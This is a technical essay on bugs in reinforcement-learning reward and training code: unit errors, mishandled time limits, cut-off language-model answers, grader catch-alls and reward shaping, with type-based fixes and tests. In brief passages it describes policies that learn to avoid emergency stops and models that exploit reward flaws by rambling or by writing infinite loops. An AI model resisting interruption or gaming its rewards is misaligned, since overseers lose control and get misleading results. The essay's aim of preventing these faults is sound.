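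Tools that track only dimensions miss errors like the delivery robot's. *SA4U* (Taylor, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes a function in the drone software ArduPilot that predicted how close the drone would come to an obstacle. The function subtracted a distance in metres from a distance in centimetres, so the drone could fail to detect that it would pass too close. The mix-up is understandable because the drone's message format gives distances in metres in more than 450 places and in centimetres in 35. The paper presents a tool that tells these units apart. It takes some units from the message definitions and works out others by running the software in a simulator and comparing variables with known quantities, such as the drone's altitude. The tool found 14 new bugs in ArduPilot and PX4, another drone program.

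A weather model had a larger error. *Incremental units-of-measure verification* describes how its authors added units to a few files of the Weather Research and Forecasting model, a Fortran program of more than half a million lines. After 18 annotations, they found an equation that converted grams to micrograms by multiplying by 10⁻⁶ instead of 10⁶, which makes the result a trillion times too small. A unit checker doesn't check the size of a conversion factor, so they probably noticed the mistake while annotating the equation. They examined only three files and chose ones whose comments already described the units, so this case doesn't show how common such errors are.

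MiniZinc, a language for optimization problems, is the closest thing to reward code in this literature. The programmer writes constraints and a quantity to maximize, and a solver finds the best solution. As with a reward, a mistake in the formula becomes part of the goal. *Unit Types for MiniZinc* (Dekker, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) opens with a program that is meant to choose products to maximize profit within a weight limit. By mistake, it adds up the products' profits instead of their weights and compares the total with the limit. The program runs and solves the wrong problem, but it doesn't compile once the weights are declared in kilograms and the profits in dollars.

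Dekker and colleagues went beyond physical units by adding counting types and coordinate types. Counting types distinguish a number of products from a number of machines, so a weight can be in kilograms per product. Coordinate types distinguish a position from a distance, or a time of day from a duration. Subtracting one coordinate from another gives a difference, but adding, multiplying or dividing coordinates is an error. The team went through 71 programs from the language's annual competition and found that 56 could use unit types, which added 7.1% more characters on average. Coordinate types were useful in 23 programs and counting types in 19. The team measured how widely the types apply and how many characters they add, but not how many bugs they prevent.

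### Weights that absorb units

Ant is a standard practice task for reinforcement learning, in which a simulated four-legged robot learns to walk. It belongs to Gymnasium, a library of training environments. Farama Foundation's *Ant* documents its reward, which adds up four terms at every step:

reward = survival bonus + w₁ × forward speed − w₂ × squared torques − w₃ × squared contact forces

The torques are the twisting forces that the policy applies at the robot's eight joints, and their term is the control cost, which discourages large movements. The contact cost discourages hard collisions with the ground. (Ant has also had outright defects in its reward, but the formula as documented is enough to show the trouble with units.) The default weights are plain numbers in the code. For the terms to add up to points, each one needs a unit:

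| Term | Unit of the quantity | Default weight | Unit the weight needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival bonus | none | 1 | points |
| Forward speed | m/s | 1 | points per m/s |
| Control cost | (N·m)² | 0.5 | points per (N·m)² |
| Contact cost | N² and (N·m)² mixed | 0.0005 | no single unit works |

The last row is a real inconsistency. The documentation lists the contact forces as three forces and three torques for each body part, and the formula adds up all their squares. Ore and colleagues found the same mixture in a robot's path planner, and seven of the ten robotics researchers they surveyed called it problematic. A unit checker would force the author to split the term in two and choose a weight for each. With a single weight, 1 newton counts the same as 1 newton-metre, which is the torque from a force of 1 newton on a lever a metre long, and the robot is only 75 cm tall. The author may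 not know they made this choice, though it isn't necessarily a bug, since the term exists only to discourage violent contact.

The units in the other rows are consistent, but they would be consistent whatever the author had written, because a weight whose unit is free can compensate for any mismatch in its term. If the code passed the robot's position instead of its speed, a weight in points per metre would make the sum consistent. If it left the torques unsquared, a weight in points per newton-metre would do the same. The weight's list of exponents only has to equal the reward's list minus the quantity's list, and such a list always exists.

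Existing tools handle such weights differently, and none solves the problem unaided. In F#, a plain number has no unit, so the compiler rejects the formula until the programmer annotates the weights, and the quickest way to clear the error is to copy in whatever unit the compiler expects. The Fortran tool behind the weather-model study infers missing units from the rest of the program, so it can fill in the absorbing unit without any message. The robotics tool of Ore and colleagues marks the product of a speed and a bare constant as partly unknown and reports a mismatch only with low confidence. Of its 171 low-confidence reports, 107 were false alarms, which the team attributed mainly to variables and constants with unstated units.

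Weights can compensate for the size of an error as well as its unit. Suppose, ignoring the contact cost, that the robot's control cost is 1.5 per step when it walks at 1 m/s and zero when it stands still.

| Behavior | Speed arrives in m/s | Speed arrives in km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Standing still | 1 | 1 |
| Walking at 1 m/s | 1 + 1 − 1.5 = 0.5 | 1 + 3.6 − 1.5 = 3.1 |

A policy that maximizes return stands still when the units are correct but walks when the speed is in km/h. The author wanted the robot to walk, so this implementation error happened to hide a specification error, which was that the weights gave more reward for standing than for walking. If a colleague later corrects the conversion, the robot will stop walking, and the colleague's change will look like the bug.

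The same thing can happen without a bug. People often choose reward weights by trial and error, training a policy, watching it and adjusting the weights. Someone who tuned the weight on speeds in km/h and settled on 1 has chosen 3.6 points per m/s. That is an implementation error if the notes specify 1 point per m/s, but if they require only a weight that makes the robot walk, the code is correct until the units of the data change.

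### Fixing units where the data comes in

A unit check becomes useful for a reward once the author declares the unit of each weight and the unit of the simulator's data separately, so that neither can adapt to the other. In F# this takes a few lines:

```fsharp
[<Measure>] type pt    // points of reward
[<Measure>] type m
[<Measure>] type s
[<Measure>] type km
[<Measure>] type h
[<Measure>] type Nm    // newton-metres

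let bonus = 1.0<pt>
let speedWeight = 1.0<pt s/m>
let effortWeight = 0.5<pt/Nm^2>

let reward (speed: float<m/s>) (effort: float<Nm^2>) =
    bonus + speedWeight * speed - effortWeight * effort

let fromSimulator (speed: float<km/h>) : float<m/s> =
    speed / 3.6<(km/h)/(m/s)>
```

The author states the weights once, with the units from the notes. The last function stands at the border, where the simulator hands over its data, and it is the only place that converts anything. If a programmer passes the raw speed to `reward`, the compiler rejects the call. If they pass a position, it rejects that too, because `speedWeight` no longer adapts. (For Kennedy's theorem to cover `reward`, strictly speaking, the weights would have to be inputs to the function.)

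Nominal types would also catch the wrong speed if the programmer wraps the simulator's output in one class and has `reward` require another. This approach is more familiar in Python, but the programmer then has to define every multiplication and division by hand. Exhaustiveness checking has no cases to examine here unless the simulator sends a unit label with each number. If it did, the checker could confirm that the conversion function handled every label.

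A property-based test of the reward formula alone would probably miss the error, because the natural rule, that walking faster never lowers the reward, also holds in km/h. A better rule compares the speed with the distance the robot moved, which the simulator also reports. In Ant, each step lasts 0.05 seconds by default, so the forward speed multiplied by 0.05 should equal the distance moved in that step. If the speed is in km/h, the product is 3.6 times too large. The test would still pass if the simulator reported distance in feet and speed in feet per second.

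### Errors with the right unit

Some mistakes get through even when every weight and every input has a declared unit.

**Degrees and radians.** An angle in radians is an arc's length divided by its radius, so Kennedy treats angles as pure numbers, and degrees differ from radians only by a factor of 57.3. Suppose the reward deducts 0.5 points per radian for facing the wrong way. It should deduct 0.09 points for an error of 10 degrees, but if the angle is given in degrees it deducts 5, and a checker that follows Kennedy doesn't report an error. The programmer can declare radians and degrees as separate units, but then a radius times an angle is in metre-radians and has to be corrected to become a length. As a compromise, the tool from Ore and colleagues drops radians in multiplication but doesn't allow them to be added to anything else.

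A unit check can't distinguish between two quantities with the same unit. Forward speed and sideways speed are both in m/s, so a reward that uses sideways speed by mistake passes the check and trains the robot to walk sideways. Durations can be confused in the same way. In Ant's simulator, a frame lasts 0.01 seconds and a step lasts five frames. If the code divides the distance moved in a step by the length of a frame, the speed comes out five times too high, but its unit is still m/s. Types that give steps and frames their own units would catch this second error, because dividing metres per step by seconds per frame leaves steps and frames that don't cancel.

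Coordinate types can also catch a missing subtraction in a speed calculation. Forward speed is the change in position divided by the duration of a step. If the programmer forgets to subtract the old position, a robot standing still 10 metres from the origin appears to move at 10 / 0.05 = 200 m/s when a step lasts 0.05 seconds. The result has the correct unit, but dividing a coordinate is an error under the rules of Dekker and colleagues. They also show how to give width and height separate units, but describe this as one of the most intrusive uses of the system because every calculation that combines the two needs explicit conversions. Taylor and colleagues attach a frame of reference to each unit for a similar reason. One of the bugs they found in ArduPilot treated an angle to an obstacle as relative to the front of the drone, although the message could give it relative to something else.

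**Conversion factors.** In F#, programmers write conversion factors by hand, like the `1000.0<g/kg>` in Microsoft's *Units of Measure (F#)*. The compiler checks the factor's unit but not its value. Suppose the author of `fromSimulator` had multiplied instead of dividing:

```fsharp
speed * 3.6<(m/s)/(km/h)>
```

The units still work out to m/s, but every speed is 12.96 times too high. The weather model's 10⁻⁶ is the same kind of error. Allen's system derives conversion factors from declarations and rejects declarations that contradict one another. If a yard is declared as 3 feet and a foot as 0.3048 metres, it rejects a yard of 0.9 metres, since the first two make it 0.9144. But it accepts a wrong declaration that no other declaration contradicts, so it helps to keep conversion factors in one shared file and test each against a known value.

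Programmers who add units to code usually take them from the documentation, which can be wrong. Ant's documentation lists the angular velocities of the eight joints in radians instead of radians per second. It also lists the robot's orientation in radians, although the orientation is a quaternion, a set of four unitless numbers that encode a rotation. If a programmer copied these units, the checker would enforce the mistakes.

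**Arrays.** By default, Ant's simulator returns its observations as one array of 105 numbers, which mixes a height, angles, speeds, forces and torques. No single unit fits the whole array, so a program that reads it gets numbers without units. Counting from zero, number 13 is the forward speed. One of Ant's options adds the robot's x and y coordinates at the front, which shifts the other numbers by two places and makes number 13 the angle of a joint in the back right leg. Reward code that reads number 13 as the forward speed will still run, but it will reward that angle instead, and the robot will learn to hold out its leg.

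Allen's system can give every entry of an array its own unit without using extra memory, because the units exist only in the types. The type checker would then reject a joint angle where the reward requires a speed. But the system is a small research language without loops, and most reward code is Python. For now, the practical solution is to unpack the array in one place, next to the unit conversions, and give each number a name and a unit before the reward formula uses it.

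## The single flag that ended every episode

A reward function can return the right number at every step and training can still go wrong, because the learning algorithm also needs to know how each episode ended. For about six years, the standard interface between tasks and learning algorithms made this easy to miss. It belonged to Gym, a library of practice tasks from OpenAI that, as Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024) recount in *Gymnasium*, became the de facto standard after its release in 2016. (Gymnasium, which contains Ant, is Gym's maintained successor.) After each action, Gym's `step` function returned four values:

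```python
observation, reward, done, info = env.step(action)
```

The third value, `done`, was true only on the last step of an episode. It became true whether the robot had fallen over, reached its goal, or used up its allotted number of steps.

A fall is a termination because the task has ended. A time limit is usually a truncation, because something outside the task cut the episode off. Programmers set time limits to keep a policy from wandering in circles forever and to train it from many starting positions. Gym recorded time limits only in `info`, a dictionary of extra details. The Farama Foundation, which maintains Gymnasium, found that many programs ignored that entry and treated every `done` alike.

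### What the future is worth at a time limit

Many learning algorithms train a value function V, which predicts the return from a given state onward. After each step, the algorithm computes a target from the reward it just received and V's own prediction for the next state, and then moves the earlier prediction toward that target. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, give the target for tasks that have no natural time limit:

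- after a termination, target = r
- otherwise, including at a time limit, target = r + γ × V(next state)

A terminated episode has no further rewards, so the value after it is zero. A truncated episode would have had further rewards, so the value function V has to estimate them. The zero value after termination also matters for shaping bonuses that depend on the state.

Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 for every step it stays upright, it never falls, and the discount factor is 0.99. The value of being upright is 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100. At a time limit, the correct target is 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100. If the code treats the time limit as a termination, the target is 1, the same as if the robot had fallen over.

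The mistake fits in one line, which Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits* labels as incorrect:

```python
target = reward + gamma * (1 - done) * next_value
```

Usually the robot can't observe the clock, so the last step before the limit looks like any other. Training therefore gives the value function a target of 1 on some visits to a state and a much higher target on the others, and its estimate ends up near an average. If all upright states look the same and episodes last T steps, one step in T gets the wrong target, and the estimate satisfies V = 1 + 0.99 × (1 − 1/T) × V.

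| Time limit | Learned value of staying upright (correct value: 100) |
|---|---|
| 50 steps | 34 |
| 200 steps | 67 |
| 1,000 steps | 91 |

An underestimate does no harm if it leaves the ranking of the robot's options unchanged. But suppose the robot can also end the episode at any time by sitting down on a charger, for a single reward of 80. It should stay upright, which is worth 100. With a 200-step limit, the bug lowers that value to 67, so sitting down looks better. The bug lowers it only to 91 with a 1,000-step limit, and the robot still makes the right choice.

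This bug is in the code that consumes rewards. The reward function itself returns 1 per step, as its author intended, and would pass any test of its output. Unit checking wouldn't help either, because rewards and values are both in points.

### How much the mistake matters

Pardo and colleagues tested the effect of this mistake on a grid with a goal worth 50 in one corner and a goal worth 20 in the opposite corner. Each move carried a penalty of 1, and an episode lasted at most three steps. The policy trained with time limits treated as terminations always headed for the nearer goal. The policy trained with the correct target learned to head for the goal worth 50, even though reaching it could take longer than any training episode.

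Their formula shows why. A cell next to a goal is worth 49 or 19, after subtracting 1 for the last move. For cells farther away, about a third of the steps run into the time limit, so each extra move multiplies the value by 0.66 instead of 0.99 before subtracting the penalty of 1. From a cell one move from the smaller goal and five from the larger, the smaller goal is always worth 19, while the larger goal is worth about 43 when the code computes the target correctly and about 7 when it doesn't.

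They trained Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, in episodes of only 200 steps. With the correct target, it learned to hop for at least a million steps, or two hours. They also revisited Zhang and Sutton's finding that learning gets much worse if the algorithm stores and reuses too many old steps. With the corrected target, the number of stored steps hardly mattered, so mishandled time limits had caused much of what looked like a property of the algorithm.

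Other evidence suggests that the bug is often harmless. In *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020) trained more than 250,000 policies on five simulated robots, including Hopper and Ant, to compare over 50 design choices. Handling time limits correctly made no apparent difference, and they thought this was probably because the limit was as high as 1,000 steps. That fits the table above, where the value at 1,000 steps is only 9% too low.

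Programmers' reports are just as mixed. In *Enhancing Termination and Truncation Handling in CleanRL's PPO Algorithm*, Josh00-Lu proposed a correction to CleanRL, a library of simple reference implementations. Two users reported that CleanRL had done much worse than a rival library on their own tasks, one of which was flying a quadrotor, until they added the correction. The developer who had left the bug in said that it hadn't seemed to matter in a comprehensive evaluation. The users' reports are anecdotes, but they are compatible with the larger study, since a custom task may cut episodes off far more often than the standard ones do.

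In principle, mislabeled endings could also teach a policy to avoid being stopped. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) studies policies that a simulated expert can halt with an emergency stop. If the code recorded such a stop as a termination, the value after it would be zero. This would penalize the stop whenever continuing would have had positive value, even if the reward code assigned no penalty for it. Recording the stop as a truncation would remove this penalty.

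### A repair that broke old programs

On July 21, 2022, the Farama Foundation looked at the top four Google results for "DQN tutorial" (DQN is a widely taught algorithm that learns the value of each action). Only one, from Google's TensorFlow Agents, handled time limits correctly. Four web pages are a tiny sample, but many beginners presumably copied from them. The Farama Foundation's *Gym Release Notes* for version 0.25.0, released that month, called a majority of deep reinforcement learning implementations incorrect but gave no count.

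That version offered a new `step` function as an option, and version 0.26.0 made it the default on September 6, 2022. It returns five values:

```python
observation, reward, terminated, truncated, info = env.step(action)
```

A program that expects four values stops with an error on its first step, as the maintainers intended. They had considered replacing `done` with a special Boolean that carried the reason the episode ended, or with an integer that encoded it, but rejected both because old programs would have kept running and silently ignored the new information.

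The Farama Foundation also considered the solution in TensorFlow Agents, where each step returns a discount factor instead of `done`. The factor is zero after a termination, so multiplying by it gives the correct target without a conditional that a programmer could forget. The foundation objected that this would also let old code run, and that a library of tasks shouldn't specify any part of the learning algorithm. The first objection seems strong, because an old program that read a discount factor of 1 as `done` would start a new episode after every step.

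This is an argument about type design, even without any mention of type checkers. If a program lacks a distinction it needs, the new interface should make the old code fail visibly. Before the program ran, a static type checker with the return type of `step` would flag code that unpacks the wrong number of values.

But an error only makes a programmer edit the line, and the quickest edit restores the bug. The Farama Foundation's *Gym Migration Guide* gives a "simple migration" that sets `done = terminated or truncated`. This is fine for deciding when to start a new episode, but leaving `(1 - done)` in the target reintroduces the bug. The guide also gives a better version that keeps the two flags separate.

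Two Booleans are also easy to mix up, and a type checker won't catch the mistake because both flags have type `bool`. In the forum thread *Migrating from StableBaselines3, not able to reproduce results*, a programmer reports setting `terminated` instead of `truncated` when their task reached its step limit. The value function collapsed in two libraries, and the programmer hadn't known the choice mattered.

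### One result with three cases

A sum type can represent the end of a step more precisely. Rust, a language whose compiler enforces exhaustiveness, calls sum types enums:

```rust
enum Outcome {
    Running(Observation),
    Terminated,
    Truncated(Observation),
}

fn target(reward: f64, outcome: Outcome) -> f64 {
    match outcome {
        Outcome::Running(next) => reward + 0.99 * value(next),
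        Outcome::Terminated => reward,
        Outcome::Truncated(last) => reward + 0.99 * value(last),
    }
}
```

An `Outcome` is exactly one of the three cases. If the programmer leaves out the line for `Truncated`, the program doesn't compile, and the error message names the missing case.

The data inside each case helps too. `Terminated` carries no observation, so that branch has nothing to pass to the value function by accident. After a time limit, many libraries automatically start the next episode and return its first observation, which a programmer could mistake for the last observation of the old one. `Truncated` prevents this bug because it has to carry the old episode's final observation. The newer library presented in *Jaxnasium* (2026), which has the same two flags as Gymnasium, stores that observation in `info`, where a programmer again has to know to look for it.

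Python needs more lines and a separate type checker:

```python
from dataclasses import dataclass
from typing import assert_never

@dataclass(frozen=True)
class Running:
    next_obs: Observation

@dataclass(frozen=True)
class Terminated:
    pass

@dataclass(frozen=True)
class Truncated:
    last_obs: Observation

Outcome = Running | Terminated | Truncated

def target(reward: float, outcome: Outcome) -> float:
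    match outcome:
        case Running(next_obs):
            return reward + 0.99 * value(next_obs)
        case Terminated():
            return reward
        case Truncated(last_obs):
            return reward + 0.99 * value(last_obs)
        case _:
            assert_never(outcome)
```

The checker goes through the branches in order and rules out each case the code handles. By the last branch no cases should remain, and `assert_never` accepts only the type `Never`, which has no values. If the programmer forgets `Truncated`, that case remains, and the checker reports the call to `assert_never` as an error. If nobody runs the checker, `assert_never` raises an error when the program reaches it, which in this example would be at the first time limit.

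With two Booleans there are four combinations instead of three:

| `terminated` | `truncated` | What happened | Correct target |
|---|---|---|---|
| false | false | The episode continues | r + γV |
| true | false | The task ended | r |
| false | true | The time limit cut the episode off | r + γV |
| true | true | The task ended on the very step the limit arrived | r |

The last row is easy to get wrong. Code that checks `terminated` first gives the correct target, but code that checks `truncated` first adds estimated reward from after the episode has ended. With the sum type, whoever writes the task settles this once by returning `Terminated`, so the learning algorithms don't have to.

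A catch-all branch switches the protection off:

```python
    match outcome:
        case Running(next_obs):
            return reward + 0.99 * value(next_obs)
        case _:
            return reward
```

This code repeats the `done` bug in newer syntax. The checker accepts it because the underscore matches every case, including any added later. *rl-triton* (2026), for example, distinguishes terminations and truncations from the edge of a data window, where the algorithm pauses to learn from an episode that is still going. If a programmer adds that edge as a fourth case, the checker reports an error at every `match` that needs updating in the version with `assert_never`, while the catch-all version treats the edge as a termination.

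Exhaustiveness checking only confirms that a branch exists, so the code can still be wrong. A programmer could write `return reward` under `Truncated`, or build a `Terminated()` at the step limit, as the forum user in effect did. Training code often runs many simulations at once and stores their endings as arrays of Booleans, and `match` can't inspect an array's elements. Gymnasium has a counterpart to sum types, `OneOf`, but Towers and colleagues describe it as a way to specify observations and actions, not the results of a step.

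A property-based test covers some of these gaps. For a time limit that isn't part of the task, the rule is that reaching it doesn't change the target:

```python
@given(number, number)
def test_time_limit_does_not_change_target(reward, next_value):
    running = target(reward, next_value, terminated=False, truncated=False)
    cut_off = target(reward, next_value, terminated=False, truncated=True)
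    assert cut_off == running
```

The `done` version fails this for almost any nonzero next value. A test can also contain the same mistake. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a helpful check for code that doesn't handle episode endings at all. It confirms that the target equals the bare reward wherever `done` is true. This is correct if `done` means termination, but if `done` is Gym's old flag, the check passes on the faulty target.

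### When the time limit belongs to the task

No check can determine whether a time limit is a termination or a truncation, because that depends on what the author wants. Towers and colleagues give the example of a race over a fixed number of laps. If crossing the finish line counts as a termination, a car that would crash just beyond it loses nothing. If it counts as a truncation, the policy learns to drive as though the race continued, which is slower but safer.

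The delivery robot's deadline is a termination, because the engineer's notes define running out of time as a failure with a penalty of 20. The robot therefore needs to observe the remaining time, since the same spot on the street is worth less with five steps left than with fifty. When Pardo and colleagues made a 300-step limit part of the Hopper task and let Hopper observe the remaining time, it learned to throw itself forward just before the end to gain distance. This works well if the task ends after 300 steps, but not if the robot has to keep hopping.

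### Answers that run out of room

When a language model trains on math problems, an episode is one answer, a step is one token, and the time limit is a maximum length. The reward usually comes from a grader that looks for the final answer, so an answer that hits the limit typically earns nothing, however good its reasoning was. *DAPO* (2025), which describes a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, defines the reward as 1 for a correct answer and −1 "otherwise", a catch-all branch that covers both wrong and unfinished answers.

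The robot's remedy isn't always available here. The method that DAPO builds on compares several answers to the same question and has no value function to estimate how an unfinished answer would have turned out. DAPO tested two other remedies on a model with 32 billion parameters. Excluding cut-off answers from training raised the model's score on AIME, a high-school mathematics competition, from 30 to 36. Another change brought the score to 38, and it rose to 41 after DAPO added a gradual penalty for length. The penalty starts at 16,384 tokens and reaches −1 at 20,480, so an answer of 18,432 tokens loses half a point.

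Later results disagree about exclusion, partly because the length limits differ. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) reports that penalizing cut-off answers adds a lot of noise when the limit is short, but that in the last stage of training, with a limit of about 32,000 tokens, the model did better without exclusion. *Part I* (2025), a comparison of training tricks for reasoning models, found that exclusion helped on short and medium tasks but did little on the longest ones. With a generous limit, exclusion mostly removed unproductive answers that deserve a low reward, many of them stuck in repetition.

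Exclusion also takes away the reason to finish. In *VL Norm* (2025), neither exclusion nor a gradual penalty helped a small model on number puzzles, and exclusion produced the longest answers. Zhou, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *EasyPPO*, worked out why this can happen when the algorithm does have a value function. If cut-off answers are missing from the training of both the policy and the value function, the policy in effect maximizes its average reward among the answers it finishes. Compare two policies, counting an unfinished answer as 0:

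| Policy | Answers finished | Average reward when finished | Average reward overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| B | 10% | 0.8 | 0.08 |

Training that excludes cut-off answers favors B. In their experiment on programming problems, the share of cut-off answers climbed toward 100% while the reward on finished answers improved. Excluding cut-off answers from the policy's updates but keeping them for the value function worked better than full exclusion or none, though cut-off answers still spiked once. *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026) also reports better results from partial exclusion. When every cut-off answer was excluded, results rose quickly and then declined. When only those that met further conditions, such as not repeating themselves, were excluded, results were steadier and ended higher.

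A separate `CutOff` case would have made each of these teams choose explicitly how to treat cut-off answers, but it wouldn't have helped them choose the right treatment. If the code excludes those answers as its author intended and the model learns to ramble, the mistake is a specification error.

Separate cases are also easy to count. If the program records only a low reward, a limit that is too short looks the same as a model that can't do the task.

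### When the grader fails

Graders have failures of their own. A program that runs a model's code against a set of tests may time out or crash, and a program that reads a math answer may find no answer to read. Many graders turn all of these into a zero:

```python
try:
    return grade(answer)
except Exception:
    return 0.0
```

This is another catch-all, and exhaustiveness checking can't see it, because Python's type checkers don't track which exceptions a function may raise. The grader has to return its failures as ordinary values first:

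```python
Verdict = Correct | Wrong | NoAnswer | CutOff | TimedOut | Crashed
```

The function that turns a verdict into a reward can then end in `assert_never`, so its author has to decide how to score each failure. Auriel W's *How to Stop Shipping Low-Quality RL Environments (with Examples)* describes simulated services that return a default value when a call takes too long, which teaches the model that such calls always succeed instantly. Auriel W, who has worked on reinforcement learning for Google's Gemini models, recommends raising an error immediately and excluding the damaged episode from training. If more than 5% of episodes fail this way, Auriel W advises repairing the environment before blaming the model.

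That works well for an overloaded server, but a model can also cause a timeout by writing an infinite loop. That should count as wrong, so `TimedOut` probably needs to be two cases. If the grader can't distinguish them and the program excludes both, a model that can't solve a problem does better by writing an infinite loop than by submitting a wrong answer.

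## A shaping bonus that was not zero at the end

The value of a state after termination is zero because no rewards follow it. Reward shaping also needs a zero at termination, which is easy to forget. Shaping means adding rewards that guide a policy toward a goal it would rarely reach by trial and error. A delivery robot that earned 100 at the door and nothing anywhere else might wander for days before its first reward, so its engineer might add a bonus for getting closer.

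Early bonuses of this kind often backfired. As Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, recounts, a positive reward for entering some area made it profitable to enter the same area many times, unless leaving it carried a penalty. Ng, Harada and Russell proposed a remedy in 1999. The programmer gives every state s a potential Φ(s), a number that estimates how promising the state is, and adds this bonus to the reward for moving from s to s′:

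F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

With γ = 1, a robot that moves to a better state and back again gains nothing, because the second bonus cancels the first. Potentials based on the programmer's wrong estimates may slow learning, but they don't change which policy is best, provided that the code handles the end of the episode correctly.

### What remains after the bonuses cancel

Take an episode of three steps through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃. Its discounted bonuses add up to

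(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

Each state in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the two ends survive. For an episode of N steps,

shaped return = original return + γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

The starting potential Φ(s₀) is the same for every policy that starts from that state, so it can't affect a comparison between them. The other term depends on where the episode ends and how long it lasts, and the policy influences both. Grześ therefore requires the potential to be zero wherever an episode ends. In an endless task with γ below 1, the term shrinks to zero anyway. According to Grześ, the 1999 paper discussed the shaping rewards in goal states, where the policy no longer acts, but not the potential of those states, which affects the bonus one step earlier.

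Suppose a robot can leave a building by exit A, for a reward of 1, or exit B, for a reward of 0. Each exit is two steps away, the discount factor is 1 and the starting state has a potential of 0. The programmer has given exit A a potential of 0 and exit B a potential of 5. The states halfway to A and B have potentials of 1 and 4, respectively.

| What the code does on the last step | Return through exit A | Return through exit B |
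|---|---|---|
| No shaping at all | **1** | 0 |
| Uses the exits' own potentials | 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 | 0 + 4 + 1 = **5** |
| Leaves out the last bonus | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0 + 4 = **4** |
| Treats both exits' potentials as 0 | 1 + 1 − 1 = **1** | 0 + 4 − 4 = 0 |

Bold marks the exit that training would favor. Leaving out the last bonus, as Grześ had recommended in earlier work, only moves the problem to the state before the exit. Setting the exits' potentials to zero works because the last bonus then cancels what the earlier ones added.

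The correct code looks wrong in a log. A sensible potential for the delivery robot is highest at the door, so the step that completes the delivery gets a large negative bonus. Someone who sees the robot apparently lose points for succeeding may reintroduce the bug by restoring the door's potential.

Grześ also worked out when a nonzero potential at the end of an episode is harmless. If γ = 1 and every episode ends at some goal, using the same constant at all goals changes nothing, because it adds the same amount to every policy's return. With γ below 1, a positive constant favors shorter episodes. At γ = 0.99, a potential of 5 at every goal adds 4.5 to the return of a 10-step episode and 1.8 to that of a 100-step episode.

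Thomas and colleagues list "Potential of terminal step not fixed to zero" among their real faults, and researchers have also overlooked the need to fix it to zero. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a paper by Sun and colleagues about adding a constant to every reward omits this condition. Adding 1 at every step with γ = 0.99 amounts to shaping with a potential of −100 everywhere, since 0.99 × (−100) + 100 = 1. On the last step, where the next potential must be zero, the bonus should be 100, which replaces all the 1s the policy would have collected had the episode continued. If the code adds only 1 there, the policy gains by delaying the end of the episode.

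Grześ also sets the potential to zero at a time limit, as do Müller and Kudenko. This is correct for an algorithm that counts only the rewards inside the episode, but one that estimates what would have followed, as Pardo and colleagues recommend, has to keep the real potential. For example, the robot that earns 1 per step for staying upright has a value of 100 when upright at γ = 0.99. If every upright state has a potential of 10, the shaped value is 90. The real potential gives the correct target at the time limit, 1 + 9.9 − 10 + 0.99 × 90 = 90, whereas a potential of zero gives 80.1.

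### Exits without a potential

The faulty code is a direct copy of the formula:

```python
def bonus(here: State, there: State) -> float:
    return GAMMA * potential(there) - potential(here)
```

Static type checking accepts the bonus because the function receives two states and returns a number. Unit checking accepts it too, because potentials and rewards are both in points. If the author meant the bonus to leave the best policy unchanged, the nonzero value at the end is an implementation error, but these types don't express that intention.

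Exhaustiveness checking helps a little. With the three-case `Outcome` type for the end of a step, the programmer has to write a branch for each case:

```python
def next_potential(outcome: Outcome) -> float:
    match outcome:
        case Running(next_obs):
            return potential(next_obs)
        case Truncated(last_obs):
            return potential(last_obs)
        case Terminated():
            return 0.0
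        case _:
            assert_never(outcome)
```

The checker insists on a `Terminated` branch, but it would accept `return 5.0` there just as readily.

As before, `Terminated` carries no observation that someone could pass to `potential` by mistake, but that protection may not last. Exits can pay different rewards, so sooner or later someone will add the final observation to `Terminated` to record which exit the robot reached. A sturdier design gives terminal states a type of their own, for which no potential exists:

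```python
@dataclass(frozen=True)
class Position:
    x: float
    y: float

@dataclass(frozen=True)
class Exit:
    name: str

def bonus(potential: Callable[[Position], float],
          here: Position, there: Position | Exit) -> float:
    if isinstance(there, Exit):
        return -potential(here)
    return GAMMA * potential(there) - potential(here)
```

Whoever sets up a new task supplies a `potential` that accepts only positions, so they cannot assign exit B a potential of 5. The zero for exits is implicit in one line of a shared function. If that function omits the branch for exits, the type checker rejects `potential(there)`, because `there` might be an `Exit`. The remaining risk is that a simulator reports the exit as an ordinary `Position` with the door's coordinates.

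### Two random episodes with the same start

Property-based testing can find the mistake without any redesign. The technique became popular through QuickCheck, a tool for the programming language Haskell that Claessen and Hughes presented in 2000. In QuickCheck, programmers write the rule to be tested as a function called a property. Generators produce random values of a given kind as inputs to the property, and programmers can define their own generators.

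Hypothesis calls its generators strategies and lets programmers build large ones from small ones. A strategy for whole numbers gives a strategy for pairs of numbers, which in turn gives one for lists of pairs. That is enough to generate whole episodes, if each step is a pair consisting of a reward and the potential of the state it leads to:

```python
from hypothesis import given, strategies as st

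points = st.integers(-10, 10)
episodes = st.lists(st.tuples(points, points), min_size=1, max_size=20)
discounts = st.sampled_from([1.0, 0.5])

def returns(start, episode, discount):
    plain = shaped = 0.0
    here = start
    for i, (reward, there) in enumerate(episode):
        ended = i == len(episode) - 1
        extra = bonus(here, there, ended, discount)
        plain += discount**i * reward
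        shaped += discount**i * (reward + extra)
        here = there
    return plain, shaped

@given(points, episodes, episodes, discounts)
def test_shaping_keeps_differences(start, a, b, discount):
    plain_a, shaped_a = returns(start, a, discount)
    plain_b, shaped_b = returns(start, b, discount)
    assert shaped_a - shaped_b == plain_a - plain_b
```

The function under test is a version of `bonus` that takes the two potentials as numbers and a flag for the last step. The property is that shaping never changes the difference in return between two episodes with the same start, so it can't change which of them is better. A correct `bonus` passes because it changes both returns by the same amount, −Φ(s₀). A `bonus` that ignores the flag fails whenever the discounted final potentials differ, which is very likely with random episodes.

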